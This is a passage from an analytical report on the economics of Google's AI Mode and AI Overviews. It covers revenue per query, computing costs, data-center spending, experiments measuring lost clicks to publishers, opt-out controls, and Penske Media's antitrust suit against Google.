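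Exchange rates are a weaker explanation for the summer slowdown. Losing the remaining one-point benefit would have lowered growth only from 17% to 16%, and rates would have had to turn sharply against Google to push it down to 12%. Exchange rates also don't directly affect the number of paid clicks. Most of the slowdown was in clicks, so advertisers' spending and AI Mode must have played a large part.

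These two causes should affect the price of a click differently. When firms cut their budgets, fewer of them compete in each auction and the price tends to fall. When Google has fewer places to show ads and the same firms still want them, the price tends to hold steady or rise. The steady 4% rise in cost per click fits a shortage of ad space somewhat better, which points toward AI Mode. This isn't strong evidence, because Google constantly changes how it matches and prices ads, and a few industries can cut spending without much effect on the average.

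### When an AI Mode query pays for itself

*Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026) took the executives' statements as an admission that growth in AI Mode was costing Google money. Lower earnings per query alone don't show that. A query that earns very little still adds revenue if the person would not otherwise have searched, but reduces it if the person would otherwise have clicked an ad on a classic results page.

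The effect depends on three quantities:

- *m* is what an AI Mode query earns, as a multiple of what a classic query earns. If it earns 30% as much, *m* is 0.3.
- *i* is the incremental share, the proportion of AI Mode queries that are additional. The rest displace a classic search.
- *l* is the share of those displaced searches that Google would have lost to a rival such as ChatGPT if it had not offered AI Mode.

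For each AI Mode query, Google earns *m*. It gives up the income from a classic search only where AI Mode displaced one, and only where that search would have stayed on Google. Measured in classic queries, the change in revenue is:

**gain per AI Mode query = m − (1 − i)(1 − l)**

Suppose people make 1,000 queries in AI Mode and a classic query earns two cents on average, as in the first invented example. If an AI Mode query earns 0.3 times as much as a classic one (*m* = 0.3), the 1,000 queries earn $6. If 60% of them are incremental, the other 400 replace classic searches. If all 400 searches would have stayed on Google (*l* = 0), Google loses $8 of classic revenue and is $2 worse off overall, a loss equal to the revenue from 0.1 classic queries for each AI Mode query. If half would have gone to ChatGPT anyway (*l* = 0.5), Google loses $4 of classic revenue and is $2 better off overall,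 a gain of 0.1 in the same unit.

AI Mode breaks even when *m* equals (1 − *i*)(1 − *l*). The table gives that value of *m* for several combinations:

| Incremental share | No displaced searches lost to rivals anyway | A quarter lost anyway | Half lost anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Google publishes none of the three quantities. Its closest disclosure is Schindler's statement on the October call, quoted by TechSpot, that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental". If so, *i* is above 0.5 and fewer than half of AI Mode queries displace a classic search. AI Mode would then add revenue as long as it earned at least half as much per query as classic Search, even if no searches were at risk of going to rivals.

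Schindler also named AI Mode as a reason for slower revenue growth. Taken literally, this means that search revenue would have grown faster without AI Mode, so the gain per query must be negative. Both statements can be true only if an AI Mode query earns less than half as much as a classic one. But Schindler may have meant only that AI Mode queries lower the average revenue per search, so a rise in searches no longer brings an equal rise in revenue. In that case the gain could be positive and *m* could be higher.

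The word "incremental" can also cause double counting, because it may already cover questions that AI Mode won from ChatGPT. Those questions must not be counted again in *l*, which should cover only people who still use classic Search today and would have left later.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the slowdown AI Mode could explain. Suppose AI Mode queries rose over the year from almost none to a tenth of the number of classic queries. If each one cost Google a tenth of what a classic query earns, the total loss would be about 1% of search revenue. Google fell about 4% short of the revenue that 17% growth would have produced. For AI Mode to account for the whole shortfall, each AI Mode query would have to cost Google 40% of what a classic query earns. With an incremental share of 60%, this could happen only if AI Mode earned nothing.

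AI Mode may well have been bigger than that by the summer, and the loss per query could also have been larger. Still, the calculation suggests that AI Mode was one of several causes. Abu-Fadel (2026) also notes this in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*. AI Overviews may have contributed too. Schindler said they earned about as much as Search without them, but that was a year before these results.

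The formula's main weakness is that it values every displaced search equally. Google loses almost nothing, and is better off than the formula suggests, if AI Mode mostly displaces weather searches, but it loses much more if AI Mode displaces product comparisons, like the runner's search for shoes. Schindler described many AI Mode queries as upper-funnel, which would make the displaced searches worth less than average but also makes it harder to sell ads on the queries that replace them.

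### The cost of an answer

The calculation so far covers only revenue, but AI answers cost more to produce than a page of links. In the better of the two cases above, Google gained $2 from 1,000 AI Mode queries. That gain would disappear if those answers together cost $2 more to produce than the classic pages they replaced.

Google doesn't publish the cost of an answer, but it has reported how the cost changes. On the April call, Pichai said Google had cut the cost of "core AI responses" by more than 30% through better hardware and engineering since moving AI Overviews and AI Mode to its Gemini 3 model. In July, he said the cost of AI Mode responses was the lowest since launch, even though the answers had become more advanced.

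Google's total cost can rise even as each answer gets cheaper. If Google cuts the cost of each answer by 30% but generates twice as many, its total cost rises by 40%. Until May, AI Mode queries were more than doubling every quarter. Follow-ups add to the total because each one, such as "yes, pricing", requires a new answer.

Google could absorb these costs, at least early in the year. In the first quarter, revenue in the division that contains Search rose 16% and operating profit rose 24%, to $40.6 billion. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, told investors on the April call that the company divides the cost of its data centers between Search's division and the cloud business according to how much each uses, so the division's profit already accounts for the cost of AI answers. But the division also includes YouTube and subscriptions, so the figures don't show whether Search's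 own profit margin held up.

AI answers also reduce Google's cloud revenue, a cost that doesn't appear in the division's accounts. In April, Pichai said that Google was short of computing capacity and that its cloud business would have earned more if it had been able to meet demand. A chip generating an AI Mode answer can't serve a paying cloud customer at the same time, so until the shortage ends, each answer adds some lost cloud revenue to what Google spends on electricity and equipment.

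### Spending on data centers

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, mainly on data centers and the computers in them, up from $24 billion a year earlier. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash, so its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was negative $9.1 billion. It had also been negative in the previous quarter. Alphabet expected to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, up from its April forecast of $180 billion to $190 billion, and significantly more in 2027.

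This capital spending can't all be attributed to AI answers. Alphabet doesn't divide capital expenditure by product, but its cloud business was growing much faster than Search. Cloud revenue rose 103% in the quarter to $30.7 billion. The cloud business also had $561 billion of signed contracts still to fulfill, according to *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary of the October call published by NetEase.

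Two other items that reduced the cash flow had little to do with Search's new design. Alphabet has begun selling its AI chips, called TPUs, to customers who install them in their own data centers, and it has to pay for components before those customers pay for the finished systems. Thomas Kurian, who runs the cloud business, said signed contracts covered all of this inventory, according to NetEase. Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine over Android. Free cash flow would still have been about -$3.9 billion without the fine.

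Some of the spending can't be assigned to either business. Google uses the same computers to train the Gemini models that write its search answers, run its chatbot and serve its cloud customers. Pichai said training gets computing capacity before any single product does, so Google would still need most of the equipment if it dropped AI Mode. It also couldn't easily cut the spending, because Rijo found in the quarterly filing that it had signed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, some of which run past 2031.

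Alphabet still relies on profits from Search to help pay for these plans. Advertising supplied about 64% of Alphabet's revenue in the quarter, down from 72% a year earlier, according to Abu-Fadel. That share fell mainly because cloud revenue doubled. Slower growth in search revenue is more worrying while Alphabet's free cash flow is negative.

### The fall in profit and the share price

Alphabet's net income fell 24%, to $26.47 billion, because of its investments in other companies. (Some reports give $26.17 billion, the part available to common stockholders.) Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.66 billion on these investments, after a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier. This swing of $19.4 billion was unrelated to how much a search earns. Operating profit, which measures how the businesses themselves performed, rose 30% to $40.58 billion.

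Alphabet's operating profit rose by about $9.4 billion, and the cloud business supplied $7.5 billion of the increase. The remaining $1.9 billion combines the results of Search, YouTube, subscriptions, shared research, legal charges and Alphabet's experimental ventures, so the rise in profit doesn't prove that Search was doing well, either.

Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in trading after the announcement and closed the next day down 12.6%. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) puts the loss of market value at $482 billion, about three times the loss on the day of the Safari testimony in 2025.

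Investors had several reasons to sell. Alphabet earned $2.12 per share, against the $3.01 that analysts expected, according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. Without the investment loss, which took off 55 cents, earnings would still have been only $2.67. Total revenue was 0.3% below forecasts, and Alphabet had just repeated that its spending would rise significantly in 2027.

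Search was one of the main concerns. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told Huamani that in a market worried about AI damaging Google's main business, "investors need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating". The size of the fall in market value also suggests that investors were looking well beyond one quarter. A shortfall of $2.8 billion a quarter comes to about $11 billion a year, and the $482 billion fall was more than 40 times that. Nobody can say how much of the fall was due to AI Mode, because all the bad news came out on the same evening.

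### Whether the gap will close

Google says AI Mode earns less because its advertising is still new. On the October call, Pichai compared this to the arrival of smartphones, when Google also focused on making a good product first and earning money from it later.

Many people doubted that Google would manage that earlier change. Fortune (2015) described a common belief in Silicon Valley that Google was weak on phones because people using them searched inside apps, where Google couldn't show them ads. Alphabet's results that October suggested otherwise. Revenue had grown by 13% to $18.6 billion, the profit margin had improved, and Ruth Porat, then the chief financial officer, singled out mobile search as a strength.

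Smartphones are a useful precedent because they also brought Google a large and growing number of searches that advertisers valued less at first. But investors were still worried in 2015, eight years after the first iPhone went on sale. Even if the gap in AI Mode is temporary, it could last for years.

AI Mode differs from the earlier shift to phones because it is meant to save people a click. On a phone, Google still showed a page of links and ads, and the user had to click on something. Clicks on phones were cheap at first, so Google's average cost per click fell for several years while the number of clicks grew quickly. In the summer of 2026, the price of a click kept rising and growth in clicks slowed. Advertisers can learn to pay more for cheap clicks once they see that those clicks bring in customers, but they don't pay when nobody clicks. A search on a phone also cost Google about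 as much to answer as one on a computer, whereas an AI answer costs more than a list of links.

The best argument that the gap is temporary is that Google had barely started selling ads in AI Mode outside the United States. Suppose that half of AI Mode queries came from the United States and earned 40% as much as a classic query, while the other half had no ads. The average would be 20%. If Google then sold ads equally well in the other countries, *m* would double from 0.2 to 0.4 without any improvement in the ads. With an incremental share of 60%, Google would break even. Google announced AI Mode ads in ten more countries on the day it published its third-quarter results, so those results could not include any revenue from the expansion.

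On the April call, Schindler also saw room to show ads on more than the usual 20% or so of searches. Advertisers have only partly adopted the automated tools for this. In April, campaigns using AI Max or Performance Max accounted for just over 30% of Google customers' spending on search ads.

Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow*, is more pessimistic. It argues that AI Mode's usage is growing faster than its revenue, and that AI Mode will always have fewer places for ads than the results pages it replaces. It considers the other causes Google gave for the slowdown, exchange rates and reduced advertiser budgets, to be temporary.

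Two days after the October call, someone posted on X that the AI Mode button had disappeared from Google's page, and Rijo considered whether Google was retreating. One post is weak evidence of that. Google often tests changes on small groups of users, and it was extending AI Mode's advertising to new countries that same week, which would be odd if it planned to withdraw the product.

Google could recover the lost revenue even if AI Mode queries kept earning less than classic searches. In the worse of the two examples above, where Google lost $2 on 1,000 queries, raising *m* from 0.3 to 0.4 is enough, before the extra computing costs. The greater danger is that the incremental share falls. The first people to use AI Mode chose it, but since the May redesign it has also received follow-ups typed under AI Overviews, many of which replace a classic search. If this pushed the incremental share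 from 60% to 40%, the break-even value of *m* would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. Google could then double what it earns on each AI Mode query, raising *m* from 0.25 to 0.5, and still lose revenue.

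## The websites that lose visitors

The break-even calculation for AI Mode counts only Google's revenue and leaves out the websites that the answers draw on. Those sites earn nothing from an AI answer unless someone clicks through, and if enough of them publish less, Google will have less material for its answers.

### Comparing searches with and without summaries

The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organization, which tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the Overview in 1%. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without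 one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with an AI Overview (26% against 16%).

This comparison can mislead because Google chooses which searches get a summary, and it favors questions and longer queries. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound has little reason to open a website, with or without a summary. Suppose Google put summaries only on questions like that one, and people had always clicked on a result for 8% of them. Pew would then have found the same 8% and 15% even if the summaries had changed nothing.

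Chapekis and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adjusting for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. For short keyword queries, the odds of a click were still more than 40% lower when a summary appeared. They don't claim that the summaries caused this, because two queries of the same length can have very different purposes. Pew also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the month of browsing had ended, so some pages may have differed from what people saw.

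Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, published a much larger figure. Law (2026), in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, raised the company's April 2025 estimate of 34.5% to 58%. According to Ahrefs' *New Research*, the company took 150,000 keywords with AI Overviews and 150,000 informational keywords without them. It then compared their desktop click-through rates (the share of a link's appearances that led to a click) in December 2023 and December 2025.

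Measuring change over time is an improvement because it accounts for searches that always drew few clicks. The estimate could still be wrong if Google added other features, such as videos, to one group of searches more than the other. The 58% also applies only to the top-ranked page. Ahrefs has an interest in reporting a striking number, and its press release promotes a tool for tracking the effect of AI Overviews.

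### What happened when researchers hid the summaries

A randomized experiment avoids most of these problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid 1,065 Americans to run a desktop browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual, and a third group got AI Mode for every search. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

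The first draft of the paper reported these results:

| Type of search | Clicks to websites per 100 searches, summaries shown | Clicks to websites per 100 searches, summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an AI Overview | 38 | 61 |
| Google produced no AI Overview | 63 | 66 |
| All searches | 52 | 64 |

On searches that produced a summary, showing it reduced clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% according to the revised paper. On the other searches, where the extension changed nothing, the two groups clicked at about the same rate, which suggests that they were comparable.

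The experiment also shows the size of the bias in a simple comparison of searches with and without summaries. With the summaries hidden, searches that would have had one drew 61 clicks, against 66 for the rest, so they were naturally only slightly less likely to lead to a click. In the control group, the figures were 38 and 63, which would have suggested a fall of 40%, close to the true effect. The bias may have been larger in Pew's data, from a time when Google showed summaries on 18% of searches, compared with about 42% in the experiment.

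The 40% fall in clicks applied only to searches with a summary, and most searches had none. Across all searches, websites got 19% fewer clicks from Google when it showed summaries. The fall was about 15% without the small difference on searches that had no summary, which was probably chance. The total loss grows as Google adds summaries to more searches. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, cites data from the measurement company Similarweb that put summaries on 43% of American searches by mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier. With summaries on 15% of searches, the same effect per search would have reduced websites' clicks from Google by only about 5%.

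Links inside the summaries replaced few of the clicks that websites lost. Radsch (2026), a critic of Google's power over publishers, reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that, according to the revised paper, these links supplied about 7% of clicks on searches with a summary. That is two or three clicks per 100 searches, compared with about 25 that websites lost because of the summary. Clicks on ads did not change measurably, but they were so rare that the experiment could have missed a small effect.

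Nearly all the loss came from summaries at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. There, they cut clicks on the first ordinary result by 48%, from 23 to 12 per 100 searches, which is not far from Ahrefs' estimate for the top-ranked page. Summaries lower down had no visible effect, so moving summaries down might restore many of the lost clicks. But Agarwal and Sen did not randomize the position, and Google may put summaries lower on searches where people would have clicked anyway.

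AI Mode sent websites even fewer visitors, only 36 clicks per 100 searches, although Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search. This result is less reliable because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or installed other software to get ordinary results back.

A second experiment, with 1,100 people, supports the same conclusion. Wang, Gleason and colleagues published it in August 2026, and Lazuk (2026) summarizes the results in *Examining New Research*. Removing Google's AI features raised the click-through rate by 8.8 percentage points, while giving people only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points, increased the use of rival search engines by 11.2 points and reduced satisfaction. People forced to use AI Mode for everything may dislike it more than those who choose it, but these results should still worry Google because the May redesign gave everyone a shorter path into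 AI Mode.

### French websites after the redesign

Agarwal and Sen finished collecting data three months before the redesign. Later evidence comes from France, where Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode together on 22 July 2026. *AI Overviews* (Fernandez, 2026), a web agency's account of the launch, reports that Ahrefs compared 963 sites' results in the 28 days before that date with those in the following nine days.

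The typical site's clicks fell by 8.8%, and nearly 48% of the sites lost more than a tenth of their daily clicks. Sites with French ".fr" addresses did worse, with a median fall of 12.3%. Some of this would probably have happened without AI. A site's clicks equal its appearances in the results multiplied by its click-through rate. The median click-through rate fell by only 5.7%, about three percentage points less than clicks did, so sites seem to have appeared in fewer searches too, perhaps because many French people go on holiday in late July.

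Holidays don't explain the differences between sites as easily. Among sites where more than a fifth of queries produced a summary, the median click-through rate fell by 23.1%, about four times as much as for the whole group. This is consistent with the summaries reducing clicks. But nine days is a short period, and people may use a new feature differently once they are used to it.

French general-news sites had about 22% fewer visits in September 2026 than a year earlier, but Fernandez cautions that Google did not cause all of this. By a rough calculation, a site that got half its visits from Google would lose between 11% and 12% of all its visits if its click-through rate fell by 23%. The AI summaries would therefore explain only about half of the fall, even at a site that relied this heavily on Google. The rest would have to come from other causes, such as weaker interest in the news or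 fewer visits from social media.

Individual publishers have reported larger losses, which are harder to interpret. Ziff Davis, an American digital publisher, said that its referrals from Google's unpaid results had fallen by about 37%, according to *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026). A publisher that gets 40% of its visits this way would lose about 15% of its total visits. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That was the worst case, and the average fall could be far smaller.

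Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. AI may not explain the whole decline, because Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, more than two years into that period. Vox Media, which began to sell parts of its business in May 2026, blamed the "decimation of search traffic".

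Small sites may be losing the most. Briefly's *Google's AI Referalls Tank, Sending Far Less Traffic to Online Publishers* reports that search traffic is down by about 60% at small publishers, 47% at medium-sized ones and 22% at large ones, based on figures from Chartbeat, which measures audiences for publishers. Large publishers are also more likely to have readers who visit directly.

### Google's reply about brief visits

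Google argues that many of the lost visits were "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and goes straight back to the results. Reid said in 2025 that total clicks were stable and their quality had risen. The argument is plausible for some searches. Someone who spends five seconds on a cooking site checking how many ounces are in a pound sees few ads and is unlikely to subscribe.

Agarwal and Sen tested this in the revised version of their experiment. According to PPC Land, they measured whether people pressed the back button, whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed on the page. None of these measures differed meaningfully between the groups. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* concluded that this conflicts with Google's explanation.

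If Google were right, hiding the summaries should have brought back many brief visits. In the revised results, people made about 37 clicks per 100 searches with summaries and 62 without them. If a fifth of the 37 clicks, about seven, were brief visits and all 25 extra clicks were too, the share of brief visits would have risen from 20% to over 50% (32 of 62). That increase would have been hard to miss. However, the experiment covered only desktops, and Google's claim could still be true of phones or of particular kinds of site.

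On 17 July 2026, Google's Nick Fox wrote that Search sends billions of clicks to the web every day and that its AI features alone send billions every week, according to ICODA (2026), a marketing firm. These figures sound large mainly because Google has so many users. If the AI features sent five billion clicks a week, that would be about two a week for each of the 2.5 billion people who see AI Overviews in a month. More importantly, the figures don't show how many clicks websites would have received without the AI features.

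Google could settle the question by publishing the results of a much larger experiment like Agarwal and Sen's. It would need to report how many websites each person visited in a week with and without AI answers, how many of those visits were brief, and how the results differed by type and size of site. Counting visits per person would show whether extra searches make up for fewer clicks per search. When Google compared people with and without AI Overviews, it reported the increase in searches but not the change in clicks on websites. Radsch notes that Google has offered neither evidence nor an independent audit for its claim about click quality.

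Site owners can see some of their own data in Search Console. Ziff Davis pointed to its impressions in the AI report there. But an impression means only that a link appeared, so a site can appear in more AI answers every month while its visits fall.

### Sites that gain

AI answers can also lead people to sites they would not otherwise have found. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* examines this effect on Reddit's discussion forums. Google's rules keep forums with sexually explicit or similar material out of AI Overviews but not the ordinary results, so these forums can serve as a comparison group. After Google expanded AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments on the other forums rose by 12.0% relative to that group, and the number of people who commented rose by 12.4%.

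The gains were more than twice as large in forums about opinions and personal experience as in those about facts. A person can get the capital of France from a summary, but may still want to read a whole discussion to learn what living in Paris is like. Small and medium-sized forums gained the most. Comments aren't the same as visits from Google, though, and interest in the two groups of forums could have changed for other reasons.

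AI Mode removed much of this benefit. After it launched, experience-based forums' advantage in comments turned into a slight disadvantage, and their advantage in commenters shrank by 59%. People could apparently get more of what they wanted by asking AI Mode follow-up questions. The data end in July 2025. Since then, Google has made it much easier to go from an AI Overview into AI Mode, so Reddit's gain from the overviews may not last.

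Losses also vary among sites that mainly provide facts. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, whose readers were presumably less exposed to the summaries. An earlier version of the work put the fall in page views at about 15%. A later version found that search referrals fell by only about 5%, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026), so the estimate seems sensitive to the method. Google disputes how the researchers measured referrals.

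Publishers' own reports are mixed too. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade group, in which the median publisher's Google referrals fell by 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025. Twice as many publishers reported losses as gains. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), based on the marketing agency's data for 53 brands, found that click-through rates stopped falling in early 2026. But those brands include companies that use the web to sell products, which can do well with fewer visitors if the remaining ones buy more, while a newspaper that sells ads by the page view earns less when its page views fall.

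Websites might also lose visitors if Google didn't offer AI answers. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* found that only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions came with a visit to another site, against 31.1% of Google queries. AI answers may therefore preserve some visits to websites by keeping people on Google who would otherwise have switched to ChatGPT. The experiments can't measure this effect because they compare Google with and without AI over only a few weeks, and more people might leave a Google without AI over a longer period.

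### Why lost visits are a risk to Google

Google needs new pages to answer questions about new products, recent events and current prices. In *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Sinan Aral, Haiwen Li and Rui Zuo warn that a loss of traffic could greatly weaken the incentive to produce new information.

Suppose one reviewer spends $3,000 testing sleep trackers and earns $3,400 from the visitors who read the results. If traffic falls by 15%, income drops to $2,890 and the next test loses money. Another reviewer with the same costs who earns $6,000 would still earn $5,100 after the same fall, and would carry on. The amount of writing lost therefore depends on how many sites were already close to breaking even, and it could be much smaller or larger than the fall in visits.

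Google would not notice the damage immediately. The reviewer's old articles would stay in the index, and AI Mode could keep answering questions about last year's trackers. When a new model came out, Google would have fewer independent tests and have to rely more on manufacturers and shops. Google can get some information from official notices, sports data and its own product listings, but shoppers can't learn from these whether a tracker still works after six months.

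There isn't yet good evidence that AI Overviews have reduced the amount of new writing on the web. The nearest examples involve other uses of AI. The number of questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to research cited in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. Liu cites a study of photographers whose pictures went into a collection used to train AI. They left the platform that hosted their work at a higher rate than others and uploaded fewer pictures.

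Sites could also withhold their content from Google. Of the roughly 202,000 sites in Liu's sample, about 11% blocked at least one AI crawler, and 7% used Google's control to keep their text from being used to train Gemini models. Neither step keeps a site out of AI Overviews. Since 31 August 2026, any site has been able to leave them through a separate setting, which Google says does not affect a site's ordinary ranking, but almost none seem to have done so. A week after the setting became available everywhere, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of the sites that blocked AI crawlers, and Liu found no sign that many had left by mid-November.

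Liu gives several possible reasons why sites stay in Google's AI summaries. A site that leaves loses the few clicks its citations bring, and Google can cite a competitor instead. If one sleep tracker reviewer withdraws, the summary stays at the top of the page and uses another reviewer's work. The first reviewer's ordinary link stays below the summary and is no more likely to get a click. Some sites may also be waiting for others to leave first.

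For now, Google has more to fear from sites that stop paying for new work than from sites that leave AI Overviews. But losing the best sites could still hurt it. Research cited by Liu found that reputable news outlets block AI crawlers several times as often as outlets that spread misinformation. If the reputable outlets also left AI Overviews, the average quality of Google's remaining sources would fall.

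Google also loses its share of the ad income when people don't visit the websites that carry its ads. Google and OpenAI both need new writing, so a poorer web would make their answers worse without necessarily giving ChatGPT an advantage. This weakens Google's incentive to protect publishers, since it would bear the cost of sending them more visitors while its rivals shared the benefit.

### What Google pays publishers

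Google has begun to pay some publishers for content used in AI answers. Liu cites trade press reports from September 2026 that about a hundred invited publishers are paid when their content contributes to an answer. Google has not named them publicly. Abu-Fadel describes licensing pilots and payment tests, so these arrangements are still at an early stage.

Paying only when content contributes to an answer is cheaper for Google than paying for access to everything a publisher produces. Publishers also can't easily check these payments, because an answer in AI Mode can combine many pages and only Google can see how much each one mattered. If ten articles contain the same fact, the publisher that first spent money to establish it may get no more than each of the nine that repeated it.

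Agarwal and Sen argue that licensing payments could replace some lost advertising income but not the other benefits of a visit. A reader who comes to a newspaper's site may subscribe or return the next day without Google, while a reader of the AI answer may not notice the newspaper's name. Licensing could also make publishers financially dependent on Google, and Agarwal and Sen suggest this may be why Reddit has hesitated to renew its deal. Large publishers have the staff and bargaining power to negotiate, but a reviewer who works alone probably doesn't.

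Google could afford to pay much more. One percent of its 2025 search revenue would be about $2.2 billion, less than a tenth of what it seems to have paid that year to the partners who bring it searchers. But this would add to the extra computing costs of AI answers, and Google already earns less per query from AI Mode than from classic search.

The price may rise if publishers learn to bargain together. A single site has little power while Google can replace it, but Google would struggle to replace every major newspaper in a country, or a site like Reddit with millions of personal accounts. Until now, Google has had an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Liu points out that those companies can't offer publishers comparable search traffic and have to pay for material that Google gets free. As Google sends publishers fewer visitors, they have less reason to keep letting it use their material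 without paying.

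## Publishers and regulators against Google

Until the summer of 2026, a site could keep its text out of Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode only by damaging its place in the ordinary search results, which brought it far more visitors than the AI features did. Publishers complain that Google used its power over search to get their material for free and produce answers that compete with their sites. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Billboard and Variety, sued Google over this in the United States. The European Commission opened an investigation, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let sites choose whether to supply its AI answers.

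### The controls that tied AI answers to ordinary results

AI Overviews and AI Mode take their material from the same index as the ordinary results. When a site let in Google's main crawler, Googlebot, so that people could find it, it also supplied material for the AI answers.

Google can use a page for AI in two ways. In training, it uses the text to build or adjust a model. In grounding, the model looks up the page when someone asks a question and bases its answer on it. Google already had a control called Google-Extended, which covers training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, a service for businesses, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. It did not cover grounding in Search, the use that takes visitors away from websites. Publishers who objected to that had to choose among cruder tools until Google added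 the last control in this table:

| Control | Effect on AI answers in Search | Effect on ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | Google can't copy the pages for its answers | Listings disappear or lose their text |
| "Noindex" tag | Removes the page | Removes the page |
| "Nosnippet" tag | Keeps the page's text out | The listing loses its short extract |
| Google-Extended | Limits training but not grounding | None |
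| Search generative AI control (2026) | Removes the site's text and links | None, according to Google |

In February 2026, a Google executive told a publishing conference in London that letting sites opt out of AI Overviews was a huge engineering challenge. Google began testing an opt-out control with some British sites on 3 June, the day the CMA imposed its rules. All websites worldwide had the control by 31 August, according to *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026).

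The control is a Search Console setting that includes every site by default, so owners who want to leave have to change it. Google's *Search generative AI control* says that the site's material then usually disappears from AI answers within a day or two. Google can still use the text to help ordinary Search process language, and owners who also want to limit training have to set Google-Extended separately.

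The new control largely resolves the original complaint, but a site that opts out can still lose visibility in Search. Google has started to show Top Stories, its block of news links, inside AI Overviews. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) suggests that a news site that opts out may also lose its place in those Top Stories, though Google has not confirmed this. If so, sites that opt out would lose more each time Google moves an ordinary Search feature into AI Overviews.

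The control is also coarse. A newspaper might want to withdraw its product reviews from AI answers but keep its breaking news in them. If the reviews have their own section of the site, it can register that section separately and exclude it. If they are scattered among the news, it needs a control for individual pages, which Google does not have to offer in Britain until March 2027.

### Penske Media's lawsuit

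In September 2025, Penske became the first major American publisher to sue Google over AI Overviews, according to eMarketer's *Google faces first major publisher lawsuit over AI Overviews*. Penske says its affiliate revenue, the commission it earns when readers follow a link to a shop and buy something, had fallen by more than a third from its peak by late 2024. It blames AI Overviews, which it says appeared on about 20% of relevant searches. Google launched AI Overviews only in May 2024, so Penske will have to show how much of the fall they caused.

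The case is before Judge Mehta, who also decided the government's search monopoly case. Penske relies on Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which deal with agreements that restrain trade and with monopolization. PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain* lists three theories:

- Coercive reciprocal dealing: Google supplies search traffic only to sites that supply material for its AI in return.
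- Tying: Google makes access to one product depend on accepting another.
- Monopoly maintenance: Google uses this conduct to protect the monopoly it already has.

Google first asked the court to dismiss Penske's case in November 2025. It argued that Penske's proposed market, "Online Publishing", was implausibly broad, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Aims to Shut Down Penske Media Lawsuit Over AI Search* (2025). Penske amended its complaint, and Google asked again in January. Google's main argument, according to Law360's *Penske Media Corporation et al v. Google LLC et al*, is that it has lawfully refused to deal on Penske's preferred terms. American law generally lets a company, even a monopolist, decide whom it does business with and on what terms.

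Google also argues that people can still click through to publishers' sites and that it has no duty to supply traffic on publishers' terms, according to Storyboard18's *Google seeks dismissal of Rolling Stone's publisher lawsuit over AI summaries* (2026). The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026) reports that Google describes AI Overviews as a lawful improvement to its product. Penske replied in February with *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026). MLex's *Publishers defend US antitrust claims over Google’s generative AI products* (2026) reports that Penske accuses Google of wrongly describing its conduct as a refusal to deal or an innocent improvement.

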